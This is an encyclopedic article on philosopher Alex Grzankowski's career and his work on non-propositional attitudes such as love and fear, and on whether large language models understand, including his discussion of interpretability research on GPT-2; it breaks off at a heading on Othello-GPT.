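# Alex Grzankowski: his career and his work on mind, language and AI

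## Who is Alex Grzankowski, and where has he worked?

Alex Grzankowski is a philosopher of mind and language at King's College London, where he became Senior Lecturer in Mind and Metaphysics on 1 September 2025. He is also Associate Director of the Institute of Philosophy, part of the University of London's School of Advanced Study, and Director of the London AI and Humanity Project, which runs events and fellowships in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. Most of his research is about representation, or how thoughts, feelings and sentences come to be about something. He first became known for arguing that some mental states, such as loving or fearing someone, are directed at a person or thing rather than at something that could be true or false. Since 2024 he has also written on whether large language models (LLMs) understand, represent and have beliefs. LLMs are neural networks that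 learn from text to predict the next word or part of a word.

His staff profile, King's College London's *Alex Grzankowski*, lists all three posts, and he still held them in mid-2026. At that time, his entry on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their publications, listed the post at King's and a part-time one at the School of Advanced Study. Two other pages are out of date. In June 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alex Grzankowski*, the author page for his article on which tasks students should hand over to AI, still described him as a reader at Birkbeck, another college of the University of London. Birkbeck also still has an old staff page for him online.

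### Education and posts

Birkbeck's old staff page, *Alex Grzankowski*, lists a BA from Cornell University and a PhD from the University of Texas at Austin. He received the doctorate in 2013, and taught and did research at Texas Tech University and at Cambridge before he came to London, according to an author note for a book he co-edited in 2018, available on The Portobello Bookshop's *Alex Grzankowski*. The note doesn't give the order of those two jobs, but Texas Tech very probably came first, in the two years after the doctorate, because Grzankowski wrote in *Memorial*, a tribute to the Cambridge philosopher Hugh Mellor, that he arrived at Cambridge in the summer of 2015 with no previous experience of British universities.

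At Cambridge he joined a research project led by the philosopher Tim Crane and funded by the John Templeton Foundation. The project's booklet, *New Directions in the Study of the Mind* (University of Cambridge, 2015), set out a programme of research from July 2015 to July 2017 on consciousness and intentionality (the aboutness of mental states). Its approach was "non-physicalist" and "non-reductive", meaning the team did not assume that facts about the mind are ultimately physical facts.

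Crane and Grzankowski later wrote together on perception. Their 2022 paper, *The Significance of the Many Property Problem*, concerns adverbialism, the theory that seeing something red is a way of sensing (sensing "redly") rather than a relation to a red object. Frank Jackson's well-known objection is that the theory cannot distinguish two quite different experiences. Someone who sees a red square beside a green triangle senses redly, squarely, greenly and triangularly, but so does someone who sees a green square beside a red triangle. Few philosophers now defend adverbialism, perhaps largely because of this objection. Crane and Grzankowski replied, in the abstract on PhilPeople, that the heart of the problem arises for every leading theory of experience, since each has to take certain facts about experience for granted.

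Grzankowski was a lecturer at Birkbeck by 2018. By 2024 he was a Reader, a British rank usually between senior lecturer and professor, and Associate Director of the Institute of Philosophy. The bookseller Abbey's lists him under both job titles in its note on *Thought: Its Origin and Reach*, a collection of essays in honour of the philosopher Mark Sainsbury that Grzankowski edited with Anthony Savile. At Birkbeck he has taught an introductory course in critical thinking and a module called Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence: Minds, Machines and Meaning, with separate versions for final-year undergraduates and master's students.

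Much of what Grzankowski published in his Birkbeck years is about emotion. Some philosophers, called cognitivists, hold that an emotion is or requires a judgment, so that being angry with Sam is at least partly believing that Sam has done one wrong. People who fear a roller coaster they know is safe are an obvious problem for this view. Grzankowski wrote about such "recalcitrant" emotions in 2017, and in 2020 he considered whether the theories that replaced cognitivism could handle them any better. In 2026, he and a co-author published an article comparing recalcitrant emotions with feelings about fiction. It seems to be a kind of mistake to fear a ride one knows is safe, but not to fear for a character one knows is invented. The article's explanation, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, is that people compartmentalize the emotions they have while imagining.

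The philosophy blog Daily Nous' *Grzankowski from Birkbeck to King's* reported in 2025 that he was moving to King's but would stay on part-time at the Institute of Philosophy and continue to lead the London AI and Humanity Project there. *Grzankowski from Birkbeck to KCL*, on the blog Leiter Reports, included a statement from him about the department he was leaving. After what he called "a difficult reduction", Birkbeck philosophy had gone from 13 members of staff to six, who together filled just under five full-time posts. He described the contraction as "devastating". As background, he cited the strained funding of British higher education, which leaves universities with few fee-paying international students especially exposed. He did not present the cuts as his reason for leaving.

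Grzankowski did not think that philosophy, or the humanities in general, was under threat at Birkbeck. The college had replaced his colleague Hallvard Lillehammer with a permanent lecturer, Jules Salomone-Sehr, and he expected it to make permanent appointments to replace himself and Sophia Connell, who were also leaving. This is a fair reason to believe that Birkbeck meant to keep philosophy going, but not that the department would regain its old size, which he did not suggest.

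### The London AI and Humanity Project

The project was running by the start of 2024, around the time of his first paper on AI. Its earliest dated activity is a summer school in Paris from 1 to 5 July 2024, with applications due by 1 February. The project organised it with the Institute of Philosophy and the AI & Humanity Lab at the University of Hong Kong, a research group led by the philosopher Herman Cappelen. The lab has been the project's regular partner since. PhilEvents' *Philosophy of AI Summer School* advertised 40 places at £440 each, half on a track in ethics and politics and half on a track in mind, language, metaphysics and epistemology. Grzankowski taught on the second track.

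It is a small operation. Benjamin Henke, also of the Institute, handled enquiries about its fellowships and has taught at the summer school. Barry Smith, another philosopher at the Institute, has also taught there and spoken at a project conference. The Institute also has its own AI researchers. Keeling, a philosopher who worked on Google's first empirical study of machine sentience, wrote a book on the welfare of AI systems with Winnie Street while both were Fellows of the Institute.

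In January 2025 the project advertised visiting fellowships on PhilJobs under the title *Senior or Junior AI Fellow*. The fellowships were unsalaried and ran from 19 May to 27 June that year. Fellows got a desk at the Institute and a chance to present their work. The project could not pay for everyone's travel and accommodation, so it offered a limited number of bursaries and three places in a shared apartment. Applicants had to be researchers in the philosophy of AI or a closely related field, and the organisers hoped for a mix of senior and junior people. The programme included lunchtime talks every Tuesday and Thursday, called "Turing Tables", and a day with researchers from Google and Google DeepMind.

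Two conferences took place during the fellowship. The first, on 19 and 20 May, was open to the public as well as to researchers and policymakers. PhilEvents' *Responsible AI* listed Rob Reich of Stanford University as keynote speaker, and the other speakers included Julia Haas and Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind. The second, on 26 and 27 June, was closer to Grzankowski's own subject. PhilPeople's *Past events* lists it as "Externalism, Metasemantics, and the Interpretation of AI". Externalism is the view that what a thought or word is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, and metasemantics is the study of what gives words their meanings.

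The second Paris summer school followed at once, from 30 June to 4 July 2025. Grzankowski's *Save the Data* (2024) had announced it on a philosophers' mailing list on Christmas Eve, with the same three organisers as before. The school was mainly for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and other early-career philosophers, but master's students and professionals could also apply. The fee was 600 euros. AI & Humanity Lab's *Philosophy of AI Summer School 2025* (2025) listed thirteen instructors, including five from Hong Kong and three (Grzankowski, Henke and Smith) from the Institute. Participants presented their research in poster sessions, and the teaching covered topics including machine consciousness, the ethics of AI and the nature of explanation in cognitive systems.

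The Institute's two main AI events in 2026 were both on reasoning and agency. PhilEvents' *Philosophy of AI Conference 2026* announced a conference in London on 21 and 22 May, with keynotes by Paul Boghossian of New York University and Murray Shanahan of DeepMind. The summer school, scheduled for 15 to 19 June, moved to Venice and gained a third host, LMU in Munich, according to PhilEvents' *Philosophy of AI Summer School 2026*. Both notices name the Institute but not the London AI and Humanity Project. King's still listed Grzankowski as the project's director that spring, so it had not closed, but it is hard to distinguish the project's work from the Institute's own work on AI.

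### Intentionality, content and propositions

Grzankowski uses some of the same technical vocabulary in everything he has written, on people and on machines. The central term is intentionality, the property of being about something. A memory of Paris is about Paris, and a worry over the rent is about the rent. The term has little to do with acting on purpose. A plan to phone one's mother has intentionality because it is about phoning her, but a stray thought of her has it too.

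Intentionality is puzzling because its object need not exist. One example in the abstract of Grzankowski's 2013 survey *Non-Propositional Attitudes*, on PhilPeople, is Jane, who hates the monster under her bed. A theory of intentionality has to explain how her mental state can be directed at a monster that doesn't exist, when ordinary physical relations, such as kicking something or sitting beside it, require both parties to exist.

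Grzankowski wrote the entry on representation for *A philosophically informed glossary of key concepts in AI*, his online reference work with Shanahan and Henke. He defined a representation as "something that stands for another thing", and illustrated the idea with a question someone might ask about an AI system's decision: did the system consider my gender or race? The content of a mental state, a sentence or a signal is what it represents. A representation has to have a content in order to be wrong. When a fuel gauge's needle points to E, for example, the content of the reading is that the tank is empty, even if the gauge has stuck and the tank is full.

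Content also helps to settle which mental state a person is in. In *The Essence of the Mental* (2023), Grzankowski and Ray Buchanan observed that a belief that did not represent Obama would not be the belief that Obama is a Democrat. *Content Pluralism*, also by the two of them, takes up the harder question of how finely to divide contents. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Philosophers known as Millians hold that a belief's content depends only on the objects, properties and relations it concerns, so the belief that Superman can fly and the belief that Clark Kent can fly would have the same content. Their rivals, the Fregeans, count the way a person thinks of the object as part of the content, so for them the contents differ.

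A proposition is something that can be true or false. English usually expresses one with a "that" clause, such as "that it is raining" or "that the shop has closed". A proposition is not the same as a sentence, since "It is raining" and the French "Il pleut" express the same proposition. The name "Cleopatra" on its own doesn't express a proposition, because a name can't be true or false.

A propositional attitude is a mental state that has a proposition as its object. Suppose three people are waiting for a bus. One believes it will be late, another hopes it will be because a friend is still on the way, and the third fears it will be. They have different attitudes to the same proposition. If the bus arrives on time, the first person was wrong, the second is disappointed and the third is relieved.

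In the abstract of *Propositions on the Cheap* (2019) on PhilPeople, Grzankowski and Buchanan describe what they call the classical account. It holds that propositions are abstract objects that represent the world by their own nature, and that a belief represents what it does because it has a proposition as its object. Critics ask how an abstract object could represent anything. In a 2022 handbook chapter, the two argued that philosophers had focused too much on propositions and too little on the relations people have to them, such as believing and intending.

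Belief easily fits the pattern of an attitude toward a proposition, but the fit is less obvious for other mental states. For example, the sentence "Antony loves Cleopatra" is complete without a "that" clause.

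## Are all mental states directed at propositions?

Some philosophers, called propositionalists, think that every mental state that is about something is ultimately a propositional attitude, even Antony's love for Cleopatra. On this view, his love consists entirely of states such as believing that she is brilliant, hoping that she will stay and wanting to be with her. In *Non-Propositional Intentionality* (2018), a collection of essays they edited, Grzankowski and the philosopher Michelle Montague observed that philosophers had come to use "intentional attitude" and "propositional attitude" interchangeably. Most of them had assumed propositionalism without stating it.

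Fewer philosophers have defended the view explicitly. George Bealer argued that a person can fear or like a thing only by having a suitable propositional attitude about it. Mark Sainsbury, who advised Grzankowski's doctoral thesis, *Non-propositional objects of the attitudes*, held in 2010 that to think about an object is to have some proposition about it in mind. John Searle suggested in 1983 that every intentional state contains a belief, a desire or both. Neil Sinhababu defended the view at length in 2015, arguing against Grzankowski among others.

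### The case for propositionalism

The view's main attraction is that it explains how attitudes work together. Suppose someone wants to have coffee and believes that she will have coffee if she goes to the kitchen. The proposition that she has coffee is the object of her desire and also part of what she believes, which is why the two together give her a reason to go to the kitchen. Logicians have a good account of how propositions follow from one another, but it is much harder to say what follows from an object, such as a cat or a bicycle.

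David Lewis described the difficulty in *Attitudes de dicto and de se* (1979). If grammar is the guide, a person can expect a cat, expect winter, expect to shovel snow, or expect that people will one day live on five planets. Lewis was not committed to propositionalism, but Grzankowski and Montague explain that he gave its defenders an argument. Attitudes cause behaviour and one another, and to describe how, we often have to mention logical relations between their objects.

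Propositionalists also point to paraphrases. "Max wants a beer" seems to mean that Max wants to have a beer, and there is good linguistic evidence for an unspoken "to have" in such sentences. For example, "Sally will want a car tomorrow" can mean that the desire will arise tomorrow, or that tomorrow is when she is to have the car. An unspoken "to have" would explain the ambiguity, because "tomorrow" could then go with either verb. The linguists and philosophers Marcel den Dikken, Richard Larson and Peter Ludlow have tried to extend this treatment to other verbs.

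Sinhababu's argument is about explaining behaviour. Jenny and Charles both desire Johnny Depp, but Jenny is a fan who wants to talk to him and Charles is a cannibal who wants to eat him. Nobody could predict what either will do just from knowing that they desire Depp. One has to know what each wants to happen, which is a proposition. Sinhababu thinks the same is true of liking and fearing. If Tim likes the taste of chocolate and Lou likes looking at it, they like different things.

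### Fearing a dog and fearing that it will bite

Grzankowski thinks the paraphrase may well work for every desire, but not for loving, liking, hating and fearing. *Not All Attitudes Are Propositional* (2015) starts from the usual evidence for propositional attitudes. If Mary believes that world peace is possible and John hopes that it is, then Mary believes what John hopes. The natural explanation is that both are related to the same proposition. But if Sally fears snakes and Sam likes them, then Sally fears what Sam likes, and the natural explanation is that both are related to snakes.

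Suppose Ann fears Rex, the dog next door. The obvious paraphrase is that she fears that Rex will bite her. Grzankowski's objections to such paraphrases, which he illustrates mostly with liking people and fearing snakes, apply here too. Ann could fear that Rex will bite her without fearing Rex, for example if she is a hand model and worries only that a bite would make her miss a job. She could also fear Rex without fearing that he will bite her, if she knows he has no teeth. It doesn't help to say instead that she must fear that something or other is true of Rex, because an owner can fear that her dog has been hurt without fearing the dog.

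The paraphrase also gives the fear the wrong object. Ann's fear of Rex is directed at a dog, whereas a fear that Rex will bite is directed at a state of affairs. Replacing "bite" with another verb would not remove this difference.

A more cautious propositionalist can stop looking for a paraphrase and claim only that whenever Ann fears Rex, some of her propositional attitudes make it so, and that these may vary from case to case. Grzankowski responds with the example of Jones, who believes that snakes are scary to him, wants to be far away from them and fears that they will bite, but doesn't fear snakes. He got the belief from bad therapy, wants to be far away because he thinks snakes tend to explode, and fears a bite because he doesn't want fang marks before a swimsuit competition. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that three of the most likely attitudes are not enough, even together,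 to make someone fear snakes. It doesn't rule out a larger set that would be enough, so Grzankowski leaves propositionalists with the task of finding one.

His other argument against the cautious version starts from an experiment on great kiskadees, birds that eat small reptiles. In 1977 the biologist S. M. Smith reported taking six of them from their covered nests just after their eyes opened and raising them in captivity. The birds gave alarm calls at wooden rods painted with the red, yellow and black rings of the deadly coral snake, but not at rods painted in other patterns. They seem to have feared the snake before they had met one.

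Grzankowski then imagines two populations of more intelligent creatures, only one of which has evolved an innate fear of snakes. Adam comes from the fearful population and Barry from the other. They grow up in identical surroundings, never see a snake, and sincerely say the same things, including that snakes aren't dangerous and that they would like to see one. Each has an identical twin with the same upbringing. When the twins meet a snake, only Adam's twin panics. It is reasonable to conclude that Adam, even while sitting quietly in his room, fears snakes and Barry doesn't, although they appear to believe, want and hope for the same things.

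A committed propositionalist will answer that Adam must have some hidden attitude that Barry lacks. Grzankowski replies that the propositionalist must then say what it is. One candidate is a desire to be away from snakes. If wanting something is partly a matter of being disposed to act in certain ways, Adam may have this desire without knowing it, since he would run from a snake. Grzankowski denies that fear consists of such a desire, because fear explains the desire. "I fear them" is a good answer to why someone wants to be away from snakes, but it would explain nothing if the fear and the desire were the same thing.

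He developed this point in *Limits of Propositionalism* (2016), his reply to Sinhababu. In one example, a man is always afraid that dogs will harm him, even small, toothless ones on leashes. When a friend asks why, he says that he has a fear of dogs. This is informative, but if fearing dogs just is fearing that they will harm him, he has only repeated himself. A propositionalist might say that his general fear about dogs explains his fear about these particular ones. That explanation doesn't work for Ann, because her case involves only one dog: she fears that Rex will bite because she fears Rex. The propositionalist would have to say that her fear of Rex is some other attitude, perhaps the belief that he is dangerous. But her fear of Rex may explain that belief too. Grzankowski considers it ad hoc to switch to a new attitude every time.

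The reply to Sinhababu also contains a test for paraphrases. "Sally wants a sloop" can be true when there is no particular sloop she wants, but "Bill fears a man" can't be true unless he fears a particular man, since it always makes sense to ask which man. A "that" clause allows the looser reading again, so Jones can fear that a disease will kill him without having a particular disease in mind. "Ann fears a dog" therefore cannot mean the same as "Ann fears that a dog will bite her". "Max wants a beer" passes the test, because neither it nor "Max wants to have a beer" requires a particular beer. *Limits of Propositionalism* presents this as a hypothesis that only checking every case could confirm. The test counts against translations but not against the more cautious claim about what makes Ann afraid.

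Grzankowski agrees that Jenny's and Charles's desires are propositional. He wants to add non-propositional attitudes to the theory of mind without removing anything, so he can explain Jenny's and Charles's behaviour just as Sinhababu does. His theory is less simple, but he argues that simplicity favours propositionalism only if that view can account for cases like Ann's.

### Love as a relation to a property

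If Ann's fear of Rex is not a propositional attitude, it needs another account. In *Attitudes Towards Objects*, Grzankowski (2016) considers a man who fears that a party will be poorly attended. The proposition that it will be poorly attended is the content of his fear, and determines what would have to happen for the fear to come true. But the proposition is not what he fears, since it is an abstract object and can't hurt him. Unlike a belief or a desire, love for Sally has no content of this kind, so there are no conditions under which it would be true or satisfied.

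Grzankowski suggested that these attitudes involve different kinds of mental representation. Fearing that Rex will bite involves something like a sentence in the mind, which can be true or false, while fearing Rex involves something like a name, which only refers to him. Ann fears Rex when her mental name for him plays the right part in her thinking and behaviour, for example by making her cross the road.

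This also gave him an answer to the philosopher Arthur Prior's version of the puzzle of Jane and her monster. Fearing a real person seems to be a relation to that person. Fearing Pegasus can't be a relation to Pegasus, who doesn't exist, but it seems to be the same sort of state. On Grzankowski's account, both fears are relations to a mental name, though the name isn't what is feared. They differ in that only the name for the real person refers to anything.

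Grzankowski revised the account two years later in *A Relational Theory of Non-Propositional Attitudes* (2018). He modelled the new version on the standard theory of belief, which treats believing as a relation between a person and a proposition. He proposed that loving is a relation between a person and a property. A proposition is true if things are a certain way, whereas a property is true of a thing. The property of being Rex is true only of Rex, so it can identify what Ann's fear is about. On this account, Ann fears Rex when she is in a state that plays the role of fear in her mental life and represents whatever the property of being Rex is true of.

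Attitudes to things that don't exist then pose no special difficulty, provided that a property can exist when nothing has it, as Grzankowski accepts. The property of being Pegasus exists, although no horse has ever had it, and a child who loves Pegasus is related to that property. Philosophers who think that every property must be one that something could have could build a substitute from simpler properties, such as being winged and being a horse.

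In 2016 Grzankowski took seriously the objection that people love other people, not properties, but in 2018 he thought it rested on a mistake. Someone who desires that Mary sing is related to a proposition but does not desire a proposition. Similarly, the property classifies Ann's fear by what the fear represents, and Ann need not fear the property. This seems right, but classifying the fear does not explain how Ann's mind comes to represent Rex at all, and Grzankowski stays neutral on that question.

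He has less to offer on the problem of names. Lois Lane's love raises the same difficulty as her beliefs, since she loves Superman but not Clark Kent. On the theory of mental names, the obvious description is that she has two names for one man and her love involves only one of them. Grzankowski did not say what makes them two names, but mentioned syntax, origin and role in thought as possibilities. The problem seems harder for the property theory, because being Superman and being Clark Kent are true of exactly the same man in every possible situation. Grzankowski largely set the problem aside, noting that one could distinguish properties more finely or add a way of thinking of the object as a third element in the relation. Both ideas come from the debate about belief, where the same problem arises, so the problem does not favour either side.

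### The 2018 volume

Contributors to the book Grzankowski edited with Montague disagree widely about whether mental representations must have the structure of propositions. Uriah Kriegel defends the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's view that no attitude is propositional, not even belief. On this view, to believe that there are dogs is just to believe in dogs. Den Dikken, Larson and Ludlow argue from syntax that all attitudes are propositional. Searle now rejects that claim but stays close to it. He still analyses being in love as a strong desire that typically comes with beliefs, though he thinks a person can be bored by a friend without any proposition being involved.

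Other chapters deal with particular kinds of representation. Elisabeth Camp argues that maps are not propositional, because their parts do not combine the way the parts of a sentence do. Mark Johnston argues that perception presents things and their individual features rather than facts. Katalin Farkas holds that practical knowledge aims at success in action rather than truth. According to Sebastian Watzl, attention consists in the mind giving some of its states priority over others, and is not an attitude.

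Sainsbury's chapter is perhaps the most awkward for Grzankowski. Sainsbury allows that "Galileo is thinking of the number seven" may be true simply because Galileo is thinking that seven is prime. If so, the grammar of a report is a poor guide to the state it reports, and Grzankowski's 2015 paper had relied on grammar a good deal. By this time he was moving away from relying on grammar. *Non-propositional Contents and How to Find Them*, another 2018 article, gives more weight to what a state represents than to linguistic considerations, according to its abstract on PhilPeople.

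Montague argued in *Against Propositionalism* (2007) that some attitudes can't be analysed in terms of propositions, and Grzankowski acknowledged a debt to her counterexamples. They disagree about the cautious view, on which Ann's fear merely depends on her propositional attitudes. Montague and Tim Crane thought that anyone who retreats to this view has given up propositionalism. Grzankowski counts it as a form of propositionalism, so he thinks it needs a separate refutation.

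In their introduction, Grzankowski and Montague admit that none of the contributors explains in detail how attitudes without propositional content can stand in logical relations. They think their side needs a logic for these attitudes to be secure, and this is the point on which propositionalism is most attractive. Grzankowski's own chapter offers some psychological generalisations, such as that people tend to want to be away from what they fear, but not a logic. He later approached a related problem in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes* (2022), which begins with Gareth Evans's principle about how thoughts recombine: someone who can think that Rex is asleep and that Fido is hungry can also think that Rex is hungry.

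In a review for CHOICE, a magazine for academic librarians, A. Jaeger called Grzankowski and Montague's *Non-Propositional Intentionality* "a must read" for philosophers working on intentionality. The quotation comes from a bookseller's page and includes no assessment of the book's arguments.

### What he keeps of propositions

Grzankowski still gives propositions a role. The thesis of his 2015 article *Pictures Have Propositional Content* fits the test he applies to attitudes. A portrait can be inaccurate, for example by showing its sitter as taller than she is, but love for the sitter can't be inaccurate. *What Acquaintance Teaches* (2019), written with Michael Tye, discusses Mary, the scientist in a well-known thought experiment who has spent her life in a black and white room. When she first sees red, she becomes acquainted with it, and Grzankowski and Tye count this as knowledge of a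 thing. But they hold that she must also know a suitable proposition to know what it is like to see red.

In their joint papers, Grzankowski and Ray Buchanan assume that people believe, intend and desire propositions. Those papers emphasize the attitudes themselves, as does Grzankowski's theory of love and fear, in which a property identifies what a state represents and the state's role in a person's mental life makes it love or fear. *Content Pluralism* is about belief and other cognitive attitudes, but Lois's love for Superman raises the same question of how finely to divide contents.

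Grzankowski has taken up similar questions about content in his work on emotion, mood and desire. Most philosophers of emotion think that emotions represent values. On a newer "attitude view", being angry with Sam is a special way of representing Sam, as having wronged you, but the wrong is not part of what the anger represents. He assessed this view in *Do Emotions Represent Values and How Can We Tell?* He and Mark Textor argued that moods are dispositions, opposing philosophers who explain moods by what they represent. In 2021 he raised a puzzle for theories on which desiring something is judging or perceiving it to be good. His essay *Awareness of Universals* appears in *Thought: Its Origin and Reach*, the volume for Sainsbury, one of the propositionalists he had criticised in 2015.

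## How did he come to work on AI?

Grzankowski's first paper on AI, *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (2024), appeared online on 11 January 2024. The journal *Inquiry* received the manuscript on 29 October 2023 and accepted it a month later, so he was working on AI by autumn 2023 at the latest. Birkbeck's old staff page lists no earlier publication on AI. It also gives no start date for his module on minds, machines and meaning, so the module doesn't show when he started working on AI.

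The Institute of Philosophy was already holding events on AI by then. On 31 May and 1 June 2023 it ran a workshop on LLMs with Herman Cappelen's group in Hong Kong. Topics included whether LLMs are intelligent and whether they can be authors, according to AI&Humanity's *Chat GPT and Other Creative Rivals*. The speakers included Murray Shanahan, later Grzankowski's co-author on the AI glossary, and David Papineau, who helped develop the family of theories of representation that Grzankowski would soon apply to LLMs. Cappelen and Josh Dever gave a talk called "ChatGPT Has Beliefs", which Cappelen's *Philosophy of AI* lists among his work on the subject.

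Grzankowski was not a speaker at the workshop, and the published programme does not show whether he attended or helped to organise it. He did work with the Institute that summer. The Aristotelian Society's *The 2023 Postgraduate Session* (2023) lists him as Birkbeck's local organiser for a general philosophy conference that the two institutions hosted in July.

He does not seem to have explained in print why he turned to AI. His paper explains only why it matters whether LLMs think or understand, because the answer affects how far people should trust them, how researchers should test them, and whether such systems could one day have moral worth.

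He soon took these questions to wider audiences. In a public seminar, Birkbeck's *Can ChatGPT Think?* (2024), he asked whether behaving like a thinker is enough to be one, whether LLMs are "just next word predictors", and whether a model could learn about the world by studying only language. He also gave a long interview to the podcast Ethical Machines, whose host, Reid Blackman, released it as "AI Understands. A Little." According to Ethical Machines' *AI Understands. A Little. Part 2* (2024), his view is that AI understands language but may not understand what it is saying.

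### Testing GPT-4 like a child

The title of Grzankowski's paper alludes to *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2023. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology, and concluded that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's. To make sure GPT-4 was not just repeating memorised answers, they asked it to combine ideas from different fields in unusual ways. After one conversation about mathematics, they credited it with "profound understanding", although it had made a mistake.

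Grzankowski calls this method black-box interpretability, because researchers judge a model only by its inputs and outputs. He thought Bubeck and colleagues had used it with some care, since they drew on psychological research about intelligence and admitted their approach was informal. Blake Lemoine, by contrast, had declared Google's chatbot LaMDA sentient because its replies described it that way. But Grzankowski doubted that even a careful version of the method could show that an LLM is intelligent.

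One of his objections is that tests made for children and animals depend on background knowledge. In a typical false-belief test, a child watches someone move some cookies while their owner is out of the room, and then has to point to where the owner will look for them. If she points to the right place, psychologists conclude that she worked it out rather than mimicking someone, because they know that adults pass the test by thinking, and that her brain resembles an adult's and has the same evolutionary history. Similar knowledge supports the conclusion that a crow is behaving intelligently when it bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle.

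Nobody has this kind of knowledge about GPT-4, which learned from massive amounts of internet text and runs on silicon chips. Grzankowski doesn't think intelligence requires a brain, and he accepts that a machine might be intelligent in a way quite alien to us. But to establish that, researchers need tests for alien intelligence, or for intelligence in general. They can't assume that a good test for children is also a good test for LLMs.

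This is a reason for caution in interpreting GPT-4's results, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 lacked intelligence. Bubeck and colleagues could reply that success at so many unrelated tasks needs an explanation, whatever the machine is made of. Grzankowski's other objection is that the explanation could be mimicry.

### A horse, a machine and an octopus

Clever Hans was a horse famous in the early twentieth century for doing arithmetic. When asked to multiply seven by two, he tapped his hoof fourteen times. Investigators tested him with and without blinkers or a crowd, and with different people asking the questions. They found that he needed a questioner who knew the answer, because he was picking up small, unintentional cues. His case shows that it matters how a task gets done. But the investigators discovered how he did it by observing more of his behaviour, so, as Grzankowski admits, the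 story isn't an argument against careful black-box testing.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block is harder to deal with in this way. Block imagined a computer, now known as Blockhead, whose programmers have stored a sensible reply to every possible turn in every possible conversation. No conversation would reveal that it only looks up its next line. Nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many sentences to store, but it is logically possible. Grzankowski thinks it could be adapted to pass Bubeck's tests too.

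Grzankowski agrees that LLMs are much more flexible than Blockhead, which follows a script, so he turns to an example by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers both people itself. The octopus has no script and learns as it goes, much as an LLM does. But it does not seem to know English, because it has no idea what "coconut" stands for.

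Bender and Koller say that the octopus probably doesn't comprehend that the signals have meanings. Grzankowski thinks that requiring it to comprehend this is too demanding and close to circular, because the octopus would seem to need to understand language before it could count as understanding language. His weaker condition is that a system that understands must handle signals at least partly because of what they mean. The octopus handles them only because of how often they occur together.

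He does not object to next-word prediction as such, since it could be one way of understanding a language. Similarly, according to some theories of vision, the brain sees by predicting its input and reducing the errors, but it would be wrong to conclude that seeing a cup is "merely" reducing errors. The worry about the octopus is that it only predicts.

### Dretske's theory of representation

It is hard to see how a meaning could make anything happen. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano who shatters a glass by singing a word that means love. The glass breaks because of the pitch and would have broken whatever the word meant. If computers likewise respond only to the physical form of their symbols, then nothing they do happens because of what the symbols mean.

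Dretske's solution, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), has two steps. In the first, correlation, an internal state S of some creature reliably occurs when a certain feature F is present in its surroundings. S then indicates F, as smoke indicates fire, but this may not affect what the creature does. In the second, recruitment, S comes to control some activity because it indicates F, and S then represents F.

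Grzankowski gives the example of a creature with a brain state that tends to occur when nutritious fruit is hanging overhead. Whenever this state makes the creature raise its arm, the creature gets something to eat, so over time the connection between the state and the movement grows stronger. The state now represents fruit. It also makes the arm go up because of what it represents, since the connection would not have grown stronger if the state had not indicated fruit.

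This "because" has a special sense, which Dretske explained with a thermostat. A strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, closes a circuit and turns on the boiler. The boiler came on just now because the cold bent the strip, which Dretske called the triggering cause. He used the term "structuring cause" for the reason the bending turns on the boiler at all, which is that an engineer wired it that way because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. The structuring cause is the part of the explanation that involves meaning.

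The thermostat's strip represents the temperature only because an engineer used it for that purpose. Grzankowski thinks the same is true of an ordinary computer instruction. A string of eight bits may mean "load address 3 into registry 6", but only because the machine's designers made it treat the string that way. The fruit-eating creature has no designer, and its brain state acquired its role through learning and natural selection, so the state is about fruit whether or not anyone interprets it that way. Philosophers call this original intentionality, and Grzankowski regards it as "the very beginnings of mindedness".

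He thinks an LLM could resemble the creature more than the thermostat. Engineers choose what to train a model on and what counts as success, but they do not choose what each of its internal states does. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the model predicts well. In principle, this process could give a state its role because of what that state indicates.

Grzankowski acknowledges that Dretske's theory is controversial, as is the idea that thinking requires symbols to have effects because of their meanings. Dretske's theory is also only one of several theories of representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, considers LLMs in light of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories, and Grzankowski classes Dretske's as teleosemantic. His argument does not depend on every detail of Dretske's version, but it does require a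 theory in which it matters how a state gets its job.

### Removing the repeated name

To find out whether training has produced such states, researchers have to look inside the model. Grzankowski calls this inner interpretability, and in an earlier abstract of his paper he also called it "White-box Interpretability". He was mainly interested in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out a model's algorithms from its weights and activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text). When he wrote, the most detailed results came from small models. He discussed two of them, both now mainly of historical interest as experiments.

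Kevin Wang and colleagues published the first in 2022. They studied GPT-2 Small, a model with about 117 million weights, and asked how it completes a certain kind of sentence. In one example, John and Mary have gone shopping together, and the sentence breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". The natural next word is "Mary". By tracing information through the model and altering parts of it, they isolated a circuit that carries out three steps:

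1. Find all the names in the sentence: John, Mary, John.
2. Remove any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

The circuit consists mostly of attention heads, components that move information from one place in the text to another. One group of heads detects that "John" has occurred before. A second group stops a third from attending to "John", and the third group then copies the remaining name, "Mary", into the output.

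Grzankowski judged this process dumb. A competent speaker might choose "Mary" because John is doing the giving, only John and Mary are in the story, and people don't usually give things to themselves. The three steps use none of this. They don't depend on the verb, so they would give the same answer if John had "sold" the milk or if the verb were nonsense. Grzankowski allowed that the model might have original intentionality about which words occur in a sentence. He denied only that counting repeated names shows any grasp of giving.

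He asked whether the model's process amounts to linguistic competence, not whether it resembles a human one, and left open that other processes might qualify. This avoids the analogy with children that he criticised in Bubeck's work. It also makes his verdict depend on a judgment about which processes are intelligent, and he offers no complete definition to settle disputed cases. The judgment seems right here, but the experiment covers one narrow task in a small model and provides little evidence of how GPT-4 handled its much harder problems.

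### Othello-GPT

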